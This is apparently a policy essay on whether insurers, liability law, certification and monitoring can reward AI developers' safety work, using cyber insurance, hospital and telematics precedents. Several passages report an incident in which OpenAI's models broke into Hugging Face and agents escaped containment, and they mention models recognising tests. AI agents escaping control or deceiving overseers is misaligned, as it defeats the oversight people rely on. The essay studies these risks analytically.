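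Early insurers inspected their customers closely. The underwriting firm J.S. Wurzler carried out 400 security assessments over three years and then charged 5 to 15 percent more to customers that used Microsoft's Windows NT. Lloyd's of London offered a 10 percent discount to buyers of Tripwire's security software. Mauro and Grossman consider these discounts experimental. Insurers often gave them through partnerships with the companies that sold the products, and did not necessarily know which products prevented losses.

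As the cyber insurance market grew, insurers mostly stopped inspecting applicants so closely. Some larger companies could get cover after a phone call. The policies were profitable: in 2015 insurers paid out only 48 cents in claims for every dollar of premiums on standalone cyber policies, compared with 69 cents across commercial property and casualty insurance. Insurers competed for this business, and one that demanded a long inspection would have lost customers to one that didn't.

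Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied the forms and pricing formulas that insurers filed with regulators in three American states between 2009 and 2016. Only one of 34 questionnaires for applicants included a question about the size of the security budget. Only 35 percent of 96 pricing formulas took security into account, according to Mauro and Grossman, and most of those used broad risk categories instead of the applicant's answers. According to a passage from the study in Schneier on Security's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many policies had a simple flat rate, others varied the price with the customer's revenue or industry, and only the more sophisticated ones used information about particular security controls.

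Ola Sage, who ran a small business, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2015 that her company had spent the previous year adopting the government's entire recommended cybersecurity framework. The insurance renewal form had nowhere to report this, and her premium went up by 12 percent because the company's revenue had grown.

These insurers charged nearly the same premium regardless of care, so the record so far is weak evidence about crowding out. Companies could not earn a discount for better security, and Sage's company improved its security anyway. The record does show that insurers can choose not to observe care even when they are able to. Wurzler's firm had found a way to assess small and midsize businesses, but competition later made such assessments unattractive.

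### Ransomware

Ransomware attacks caused far more claims in 2019 and 2020 than insurers had expected. American cyber insurers paid out 67 cents per dollar of premiums in 2020, up from 41 cents in 2015, counting both standalone and packaged policies. The 2020 figure was still slightly below the average for all property and casualty insurance, but it varied widely among cyber insurers, from 25 cents at one to $1.14 at another.

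Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, take this as evidence of how little insurers knew about the risk they were insuring.

Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, saying the sudden move to remote work exposed companies to risks nobody had planned for. Insurers had coped well with earlier shocks. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry paid out only 32 percent of its premiums that year. The pandemic could reasonably explain part of the surge, but it can't account for losses that began in 2019.

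The losses made insurers stricter. By 2022 they were asking for backups, staff training, plans for responding to an attack and prompt software updates, according to Tech Newsday's *Cyber Insurance Companies Demand Greater Risk Management Policies* (2022). Above all, they wanted multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

In July 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after ransomware struck a server that lacked multi-factor authentication. Travelers alleged that the company had misstated the facts on its application, as Mondaq's *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS* reports. This kind of check after an accident, which Shavell's model relies on, gives customers a strong reason to have multi-factor authentication in place.

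A premium discount for a security control gives companies more reason to adopt the control than to use it well. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that a company can encrypt its data badly, or switch on multi-factor authentication but forget some old accounts. Insurers use questionnaires to check whether a customer has the control, but they mostly can't see how well the customer configures and updates it, so even a single precaution involves both measured and unmeasured effort.

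### Did the required controls reduce claims?

The evidence is thin. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard but gives no data on adoption or claims. Trout takes insurers' agreement on multi-factor authentication and on software that monitors individual computers for attacks as proof that they can identify lasting precautions, but their agreement does not show how well these precautions work. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence about which of the controls they require work best.

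A fall in the share of premiums paid out as claims would not settle the question either. An insurer that pays $67 in claims on $100 of premiums can halve that ratio by doubling its prices, without preventing any attacks. According to Trout, both the ratio and premiums have since returned to about their pre-pandemic levels, which is more encouraging because claims must have fallen too. The new controls may be part of the reason, but Mauro and Grossman report that insurers also added exclusions during those years, which reduce claims without making anyone safer.

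A better test would compare similar companies that had to adopt a control at different times, much as Yin and colleagues compared filling stations in Michigan with those in neighbouring states. It would have to count attacks as well as insured losses. Insurers hold much of the data needed, but the way they handle claims has left gaps in it.

### Findings that nobody writes down

When a company reports a breach, its cyber insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation and limit what the company might owe. A written report of the company's mistakes could help the people suing it. Schwarcz and Wolff say these lawyers therefore sometimes don't want investigators to record or share which safeguards were in place. Insurers may then be unable to tell, even from their own claims files, whether a breached customer had been using the controls they required.

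Trout, who is more hopeful about insurance in general, describes the same practice. Some lawyers stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. This makes the company less likely to lose its lawsuit but more likely to be attacked again in the same way. Neither account says how common this is.

A liability insurer saves money when a developer reduces either harm or its legal liability for harm, which are separate tasks. Where legal work is cheaper, the insurer has reason to pay for it, even though this hinders the hidden safety work that the insurer already overlooks.

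AI developers could lose a great deal if their insurers adopted the same habit. OpenAI published a detailed account of how its models broke into Hugging Face. A lawyer concerned only with lawsuits might have advised against writing much of that down. Trout proposes making disclosure compulsory. Laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches left companies less to hide, and Trout says that insurers and policyholders then put more effort into preventing harm.

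### Will AI insurance go the same way?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect that AI insurers will also set premiums mainly by a company's size and industry. They think this may be enough to keep the insurers solvent, but developers will see that spending on safety won't lower their premiums. In the $4 million example, this is the flat premium, under which the team does neither project.

Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons why insurers may struggle to learn which AI safeguards work. Companies rarely have to report AI incidents, and when someone uses AI to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Few insurers employ people who can assess a frontier model, and brokers and customers will press insurers to keep assessments short. Experts agree on broad practices such as audits and red teaming but disagree about what else counts as good practice. An insurer that doesn't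 know which safeguards work may settle for symbolic ones that look good in court. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are public and frequent enough for insurers to learn from.

CSIS does agree that the cyber market matured without ever developing a reliable way to verify customers' security. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham draw an optimistic conclusion from the same history. They predict that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, and they describe cyber insurance as a thriving $16.5 billion business in the United States alone. That figure looks high, since Mauro and Grossman cite an estimate of $15.5 billion for the whole world in 2024. Both predictions could come true, because a market can cover a lot of losses without preventing many.

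Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' networks for weaknesses instead of relying only on an annual form. Besides adjusting premiums, they can refuse to cover a company that lacks a basic protection. Trout suggests that AI insurers might require defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads.

With requirements of this kind, an insurer doesn't have to work out how large a discount should be, but the multitask problem remains because the insurer can require only what it can check. Requirements may even make the problem worse, since a developer that might lose its whole policy over a missing control has more reason to move its best people onto that control than a developer that would lose a small discount.

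Frontier developers also differ from the customers that cyber insurers stopped inspecting. Many were small companies paying small premiums, and a week of an engineer's time could have cost the insurer more than it earned from the policy. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more attention. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adds a premium surcharge for those it rates poorly. Its ratings agree reasonably well with the government regulator's findings and with the industry's mostly private safety index.

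Nuclear insurance is the best reason to doubt that AI insurance must repeat the history of cyber insurance. But American Nuclear Insurers has a legal monopoly on some compulsory cover, so it can insist on a thorough inspection without losing the customer. Its engineers also assess a technology that changes slowly. Without a similar change in the law, Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction seems more likely to hold for AI, although a developer buying several hundred million dollars of cover might get closer scrutiny than they expect.

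Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require developers to report incidents and test their models. They admit that regulators would also struggle to decide which safeguards to demand, and Trout makes the same point in defence of insurers. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them, and neither insurers nor government agencies can easily hire them away.

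### Catastrophes and the insurer's limit

Weil thinks there is less of a trade-off than it appears between safety work that reduces insured losses and work that reduces uninsured ones. Better security against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents all reduce the ordinary losses that insurers pay for, and would also help prevent a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach supports this, because weakened safeguards and a containment failure caused a fairly modest incident and could have contributed to a much worse one.

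But Weil concedes that extreme, very unlikely disasters probably won't affect premiums, because an insurer's losses stop when it runs out of money. In practice they stop much sooner, at the policy limit. Suppose a research project would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000, preventing $100 million of expected harm. An insurer that has sold $50 million of cover would save only $5,000 in expected claims, so it couldn't justify a larger discount than that, even if it understood the research perfectly. With a policy limit of $2 billion, roughly the minimum that Trout wants governments to require for catastrophic risks, the insurer would save $200,000.

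The developer has its own money at stake too. With $131 billion, as Mowshowitz estimated for Anthropic, a company would save about $13 million in expected liability by funding the project. If the project cost $20 million, liability would not give the company enough reason to fund it, even though society would gain $100 million. A security measure that cut the chance of a $40 million claim from 10 percent to 5 percent could earn a discount of $2 million. If one team has to choose between the two, liability and insurance can both favour the security measure, even though its benefit is smaller.

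Weil's argument works when a measure that lowers premiums also reduces the risk of more serious harm. A developer that installs better containment to save $2 million in premiums also becomes less likely to lose control of a dangerous model, and nobody has to measure that second effect. The argument applies less well to research that prevents few everyday claims, such as finding out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

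### The work most at risk of neglect

Research into why models develop unwanted aims and how to detect them is probably the safety work most likely to be crowded out. It needs scarce specialists, it may take years, and an insurer has no good way to tell a promising project from a poor one. Most of its value lies in preventing harms too large for any policy to cover. Much of the benefit also goes to rival developers, who can read the results.

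The search for unknown kinds of failure is nearly as likely to be crowded out. A developer can earn a discount when its model passes a standard test, but its premium may rise if an open-ended search finds a new problem. Investigating near misses carries the same risk, and it also produces documents that could help someone sue. Developers are much less likely to neglect login controls, activity logs and filters for dangerous requests, because insurers can check these measures and they prevent ordinary claims.

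A discount for high safety test scores could reward a model's capability rather than the developer's hidden safety work. Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks rise closely with models' general capability and with the computing power used to train them. A developer could then earn the discount by training a larger model, which it wanted to do anyway, and the insurer might charge less for a model that could do more damage. To avoid this, the insurer could compare each model with others of similar capability and reward only the difference in score. Scores on some safety benchmarks don't rise with capability in this way and would be a better basis for a discount.

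Another way to protect work that nobody can measure is to give it to different people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does best by putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and the rest in another, with weak ones. A developer could likewise keep a separate research team and not reassign its staff or computing power when an insurer offers a discount for something else. The insurer could write minimum levels of staff and computing power into the policy. The developer might still relabel other work as research, but it would find it harder to pay for a visible control by closing the team.

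## Can compliance with laws and standards stand in for care?

An insurer that cannot judge a developer's research can still require the developer to obey the law and hold a recognised certificate. Because someone else does the inspecting, the insurer doesn't have to hire people who understand frontier models or persuade the developer to let them in. The condition is also easy to enforce, since after an accident a judge only needs to check the certificate and its dates.

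How much compliance reduces claims depends on what the developer had to do to comply. A building inspector learns much more about safety by measuring the width of a fire escape than by checking only that the owner has written a fire plan. It also matters how many developers comply. If all frontier developers comply with the same law, the law may make them all safer, but their compliance gives an insurer no reason to charge one less than another.

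### What each law or standard can prove

| Law or standard | Status in December 2026 | What a developer can prove by complying | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | It published a safety plan and reports certain incidents | Whether the plan is any good |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration with the state | Whether the plan is any good |
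| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the AI Act | It set limits on risk and assessed its models against them | Whether the limits are strict enough |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary international standard, published in 2023 | An auditor found a working system for managing AI risks | How safe any particular model is |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary industry standard, launched in 2025 | An AI agent passed a set of tests | How the developer trains models and uses them internally |

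SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the plan, including the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each one, so it could comply whether it gives evaluators three months or three days.

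A developer must also follow its own plan and may not make materially false statements about it. Breaking either rule can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. These rules give developers a reason to write vague plans. A developer that promises to monitor every AI agent it runs internally breaks the law if it misses some, but it would be hard to show that a developer had broken a promise to monitor agents "as appropriate". If an insurer gave a discount for obeying SB 53, both developers could claim it, and the one with the vague plan would find it easier to keep.

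New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), whereas California usually allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). On 17 November, New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

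The incident reports could eventually help insurers more than the plans do. Schwarcz and Wolff support SB 53's emphasis on reporting partly because cyber insurers failed for more than two decades to collect good data on their own. But both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, and California will publish only anonymised totals. So an insurer would have to require the developer, as a condition of the policy, to send it a copy of each report.

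Many near misses also fall outside the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. California's law would probably cover a case like that only if the models had used deception to get around the developer's controls, the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met these conditions.

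California sued OpenAI over that breach in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and nuisance. OpenAI may have a good answer to these allegations, but if they are true, an insurer that relied on its public assurances would have charged too little. Those assurances would also be useful evidence for people suing OpenAI.

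### Publishing a plan or reaching a level of safety

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a maximum level of risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

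Lawmakers had a reason for stopping there. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma: early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while late ones leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies power to check their claims. That may be a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but it gives insurers little help with pricing, because nobody has yet established how much a published plan reduces expected claims.

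Two recent proposals would go further. On 18 November California's government operations agency recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommended giving the state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

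Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* that the Trump administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight. An insurer could give more weight to compliance with a rule of this kind, because any model on sale would have passed an assessment. That assessment would still depend on tests that a model may recognise as tests.

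The European Union's code of practice requires AI developers to do more than publish information, but it doesn't set the level of safety they must reach. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can use the code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, assess each model against that limit, and hold back any model that exceeds it. The developer proposes the limit, so a company that tolerates more risk can comply with less effort.

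European penalties are much larger than American ones. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Developers therefore have more reason to take the European code seriously, as long as the Commission can tell when they break it.

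ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has made particular people responsible for AI risks, assesses those risks regularly and corrects the problems it finds. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. An insurer could reasonably take this as a sign of an orderly company, but a hospital using one AI scheduling tool can hold the same certificate as a company training frontier models.

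AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, developed it for AI agents that businesses use, such as customer-service bots. It combines checks on a company's procedures with repeated technical tests, for example of whether an agent leaks private data or can be talked into harmful behaviour. AIUC also arranges insurance for certified agents, so it has some reason to want the tests to predict claims. That reason is stronger if AIUC bears more of each loss itself instead of passing it to other insurers.

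An insurer could reasonably use AIUC-1 to price claims about a particular agent from a frontier developer. But AIUC-1 would have been a poor guide to the risk of the Hugging Face breach, because the model mainly responsible was never a product.

### Discounts for English hospitals

England tried discounts for certified safety on a large scale. The Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, set up in 1995, works much like a mutual insurer for public hospitals, which pay into it every year to fund compensation for injured patients. Until 2014, it cut a hospital's contribution by 10, 20 or 30 percent for reaching level 1, 2 or 3 of its risk-management standards. A hospital that would otherwise have paid £5 million a year could save £1.5 million by reaching level 3.

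In the scheme's later years, a hospital needed written safety policies to reach level 1. For level 2, it had to show assessors that staff followed the policies, and for level 3, that it monitored whether the policies were working and fixed those that weren't. SB 53 requires AI developers to have written policies, which is roughly level 1, and makes it illegal not to follow them, as level 2 would require, but it does not provide for assessors to check.

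In *The impact of risk management standards on patient safety*, Paul Fenn and colleagues examined whether higher levels made patients safer. They measured safety by infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, between 2001 and 2008. This was a good measure because hospitals had to report MRSA in the bloodstream whether or not a patient sued. Hospitals that had reached higher levels had fewer infections, which appears to favour the scheme.

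That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the discounts caused the improvement. A well-run hospital may be good at passing assessments and at keeping its wards clean. The government was pressing every hospital to reduce MRSA during those years, and some may have responded better than others. Infection control is also an easy case for a standard, because hospitals already knew that washing hands and isolating patients worked. Frontier developers have no equally well-understood way to stop a model from acquiring unwanted aims.

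The scheme later dropped the levels and gave more weight to the claims made against each hospital. In 2018 it began rewarding compliance again, this time in maternity care. Hospitals now pay an extra 10 percent on their maternity contributions and get it back if they certify that they have completed ten safety actions. Shrewsbury and Telford, a hospital trust at the centre of a major maternity scandal, received nearly £1 million this way and later had to repay it. The scheme had relied largely on the trust's own declaration, which was cheaper than sending assessors.

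The British government reports that organisations with the five basic computer security controls covered by its Cyber Essentials certificate make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Some of that gap probably reflects the kind of organisation that chooses to get certified. But some of it is probably a real effect, because firewalls and prompt software updates block common attacks. Both British examples suggest that certificates work best where people already know which precautions prevent the harm.

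### Underwriters Laboratories and the rating agencies

Supporters of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products. As Weil recounts, UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. Electricity was new, and the insurers paid when badly wired buildings burned down, so a lenient test would have cost them money.

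Manufacturers now pay UL to test their products. Weil thinks this works despite the apparent conflict of interest because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might electrocute, so buyers want a mark they can trust. But a frontier model might help an attacker damage a company that never used it, and the developer's customers have much less reason to insist on a strict test for that risk.

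UL also has an easier job than a certifier of frontier AI would. A toaster's design is fixed by the time it leaves the factory, and engineers know the main ways it can start a fire. After an AI model has been evaluated, its developer may update it, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards for research. A similar body for frontier AI would have to certify both the model and the conditions in which the developer uses it, and would have to reinspect them often.

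Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show how certification can fail. Banks that sold bundles of mortgages chose and paid the agencies that rated those bundles. An agency that gave a harsh rating could lose the business to a more lenient rival, and many securities with the highest rating later collapsed. Financial rules made matters worse by allowing some investors to hold only securities with good ratings, so sellers needed those ratings whether or not anyone believed them.

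An AI certificate that brought a premium discount would be in a similar position, because the developer would want it for the discount and would prefer the cheapest way to get it. An insurer can limit this problem by refusing to recognise lenient certifiers, and it has reason to do so because it pays when they are wrong. Weil gives the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate vehicles. Because carmakers don't pay for the ratings, they cannot switch to a more lenient rater.

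### The dispute over independent verification organisations

In 2026 American lawmakers had to decide which of these precedents AI oversight would follow. Several lawmakers favoured independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government approves to assess AI developers. The idea owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who advised on California's November recommendations. In her version, which she calls regulatory markets, the government sets the outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators.

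Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a related system of "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. A nonprofit called Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, which supported the California bill that came out of this work.)

The argument for private verifiers starts from the limits of government agencies, which understand frontier models less well than developers do and whose detailed rules may be obsolete by the time they take effect. Private verifiers could pay enough to hire specialists and could change their tests without waiting for a legislature. Competition would push them to find better and cheaper methods. They could also give insurers an expert assessment that does not come from the developer, which insurers now lack.

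Weil objects that developers would normally choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and competition then rewards this instead of accuracy. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of an early version of the bill, raised the same concern about a race to the bottom.

The verifiers' supporters reply that a government can revoke the licence of any verifier that passes developers too easily. Weil doubts this, because a government able to second-guess technical judgments about frontier models would have much less need for private verifiers.

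Revocation is also slow if the government waits for an accident. Suppose a verifier approves a careless developer that has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. Over a three-year licence, the chance that a disaster exposes the verifier is about 6 percent. The threat of revocation is even weaker if few other verifiers could take over. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise, and counted itself among them. A government might hesitate to close one of four verifiers when several developers depend on its certificates.

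A government could, however, catch some lenient verifiers even if it were no better at evaluation than they are. It could have a second verifier repeat a sample of assessments, or assign verifiers to developers at random. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a combination of such reforms with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories polluted less.

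This supports Weil's diagnosis, but it suggests that changing who chooses and pays the verifier can fix much of the problem without making the verifier an insurer. AI is a harder case because two competent, honest evaluators might disagree about a model's risk, whereas a second inspector can measure smoke from a chimney and get a clear answer.

The laws and bills so far differ on these points:

- The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.
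- Connecticut enacted a pilot under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
- California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates official recognition for verifiers but does not require any developer to use one.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists Virginia as a third state with such a framework, but Weil reports that Virginia has only asked a commission to study the idea.

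SB 813 partly addresses the payment problem. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying extra for a pass, but not from hiring a different verifier the next year, which is the pressure that worries Weil.

The law gave the state until 2028 to write its criteria for verifiers, but Moses reports that the deadline is now 1 May 2027. From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Until the state approves verifiers, insurers have no California certificate to rely on.

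### A liability shield for certified firms

The first version of SB 813, which was later changed substantially, gave the maker of a certified model and businesses that used it a complete defence against claims for injury and property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under that version, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

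A shield like this changes the developer's return on safety spending. Suppose a developer without the shield would pay for all the harm it causes, which is expected to total $20 million. Certification requires precautions that cost $2 million and prevent $3 million of expected harm. The $6 million evaluation programme from earlier would prevent another $10 million, but the certifier doesn't require it.

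Without a shield, the developer takes the certifier's precautions and runs the programme, because each saves more than it costs. With a complete shield, it pays $2 million for certification and owes nothing after an accident, so spending another $6 million on the programme would save it nothing. The harm prevented falls from $13 million to $3 million, and victims bear the remaining $17 million.

Insurance cannot fix this, because an insurer with no claims to pay has no reason to reward care with lower premiums. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, similarly argue that premiums stop tracking risk once the law stops holding companies liable. They also warn that a liability shield would greatly reduce the incentive to take any precaution that the rules don't expressly require.

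The shield could even discourage companies from looking for problems. It excluded only intentional misconduct, so the committee's staff feared that a business using a certified model would avoid examining the model's dangers so that nobody could later show the business had known about them.

The case for a shield is stronger where liability deters very little anyway. If the damages from a disaster would be many times what the developer could pay, or if victims could never prove which model was responsible, removing the right to sue would sacrifice little deterrence. Requiring precautions in exchange could then be a net gain. But the original bill also covered ordinary injuries, where developers can pay the damages and courts can often identify the cause.

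A weaker defence does less to discourage safety effort. After the committee objected, the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. If certification defeated half of the claims that would otherwise succeed, the evaluation programme would save the developer $5 million, still less than it costs. If it defeated a fifth of them, the programme would save $8 million, so the developer would run it.

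The version that became law has no presumption. It makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Weil and Arnold note that companies could already point to good practices as evidence of reasonable care, so the change may be small. The more weight courts give such evidence, the more it will protect developers from liability. If courts give it only modest weight, a developer will still owe damages for many accidents that a certifier's checklist fails to prevent, and an insurer will still have a reason to reward precautions beyond the checklist.

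## Could insurers monitor developers continuously?

A certificate records what an auditor found on particular days, but a developer can change its models or safety practices a week later. An insurer that kept monitoring the developer after selling the policy could raise the price or require a fix as soon as precautions slipped. Insurers already monitor some drivers, who let a device in the car report how they brake, and nuclear power plants, which admit the insurers' engineers.

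### How driving data enter the premium

Car insurers usually start with a base rate and multiply it by factors for the driver's age, the car, the neighbourhood and past claims. None of these factors measures how carefully the customer has driven recently. Telematics, the use of sensors to record driving, lets the insurer add one that does.

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) describes how this worked at a large American insurer. A new customer who accepted the device got about 5 percent off immediately. For up to six months, the device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and beeped when the driver did something that would count against the score. The insurer then adjusted the customer's renewal price for as long as they stayed. That price averaged 7 percent less than an unmonitored customer would have paid, or about $27 off the average six-month liability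 premium of $380, though drivers with bad scores could pay more.

A car insurer needs crash records to know which driving habits to penalise. Progressive, an early user of telematics, found that drivers who brake hard more than eight times in 500 miles are 73 percent more likely to have an accident (Reimers and Shiller, 2018, *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*).

### Safer drivers or safer driving?

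Monitored drivers have fewer accidents. This may be because monitoring makes people drive more carefully, or because careful people are more willing to be monitored. Jin and Vasserman separated the two explanations using data on more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. In their first six months, monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer liability claims each than similar unmonitored drivers, a large difference given an average of about 0.05.

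After the devices were removed, monitored drivers' claims rose by 0.009 compared with those of unmonitored drivers. If the monitored drivers had simply been more careful people, their claims would have stayed just as low. So about 64 percent of the original gap came from people driving more carefully while they were monitored, and the rest came from safer drivers opting in. Jin and Vasserman calculate that monitoring for a full six months made the same driver about 30 percent safer.

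The improvement in driving did not last. Drivers kept their discount, and once the insurer had fixed their scores, careful driving earned them nothing more. The insurer still gained lasting information about their risk. The best-scoring fifth of drivers went on to make 60 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the worst-scoring fifth made 40 percent more.

These results cover only people who volunteered, and others might find it harder to change how they drive. They also count claims rather than crashes, and a driver hoping for a discount might pay for a dented bumper without filing a claim. Jin and Vasserman reduced that problem by counting only liability claims, which involve another driver. But Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, later argued that claims data may reflect when people use their insurance more than how often they crash.

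Data from the devices themselves avoid this difficulty. In *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017) studied 135,540 people who asked a major American insurer for a quote, about 30 percent of whom accepted monitoring. They compared each driver with that driver's own first week and found that hard braking fell by 21 percent over six months, but mileage did not fall. The published version, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), reports the same figure for hard braking.

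The raw averages fell further, from 5.5 hard brakes a day to fewer than 3, but about 35 percent of drivers left the programme early. Many left in weeks 11 and 12, just after the insurer updated their discounts, and they probably included some of the hardest brakers. Soleymanian and colleagues had no sensor data from before or after monitoring. Drivers may have been more careful from the first day, in which case 21 percent is too low, or they may have returned to their old habits afterwards. The online appendix to *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* offers weak evidence of lasting change. Over two years, the insurer's ordinary risk score, which averaged about 52, improved by 0.41 points more for monitored customers, but customers who volunteered might have improved by that much anyway.

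Insurers introduced telematics programmes in different states at different times, mostly between 2008 and 2014, so Reimers and Shiller could compare fatal accidents across states before and after each launch. They found that each additional insurer with a programme reduced the number of vehicles in fatal accidents by 1.6 percent. They still found a reduction after controlling for changes in road safety where each crash happened, such as better lighting. The benefit was largest in the first few years of a programme and then faded, which fits Jin and Vasserman's finding that drivers stop being careful when monitoring ends.

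By 2014 the average state had 2.88 programmes, which implies 4.6 percent fewer vehicles in fatal accidents. Reimers and Shiller assumed that 9 percent of drivers had enrolled, so each must have cut their risk by about half. Jin and Vasserman cite an estimate that monitoring covered less than 4 percent of the market that year. At 4 percent, enrolled drivers would have had to cut their risk by 115 percent, which is impossible unless other drivers also benefited. Some did, since a driver who avoids a collision spares the other car too. Jin and Vasserman add that Reimers and Shiller's dates put the launch of one insurer's programme up to four years too early in some states. Monitoring probably prevents some deaths, but the 50 percent estimate is too high to rely on.

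### Discounts, warnings and refusals

Even with good data, an insurer does not have to pass on the whole saving. According to a 2014 filing, Progressive paid 31 cents in claims per dollar of premium from its safest monitored drivers, compared with an industry average of about 64 cents. These drivers' premiums fell by much less than their risk, so premium responsiveness was well below 1. Reimers and Shiller found that the first insurer to offer telematics in a state initially raised its profits by about 14 percent, and that nearly all of this gain disappeared once three or four rivals offered it too. An AI developer with only one or two willing insurers could prove it was careful and still receive little of the saving.

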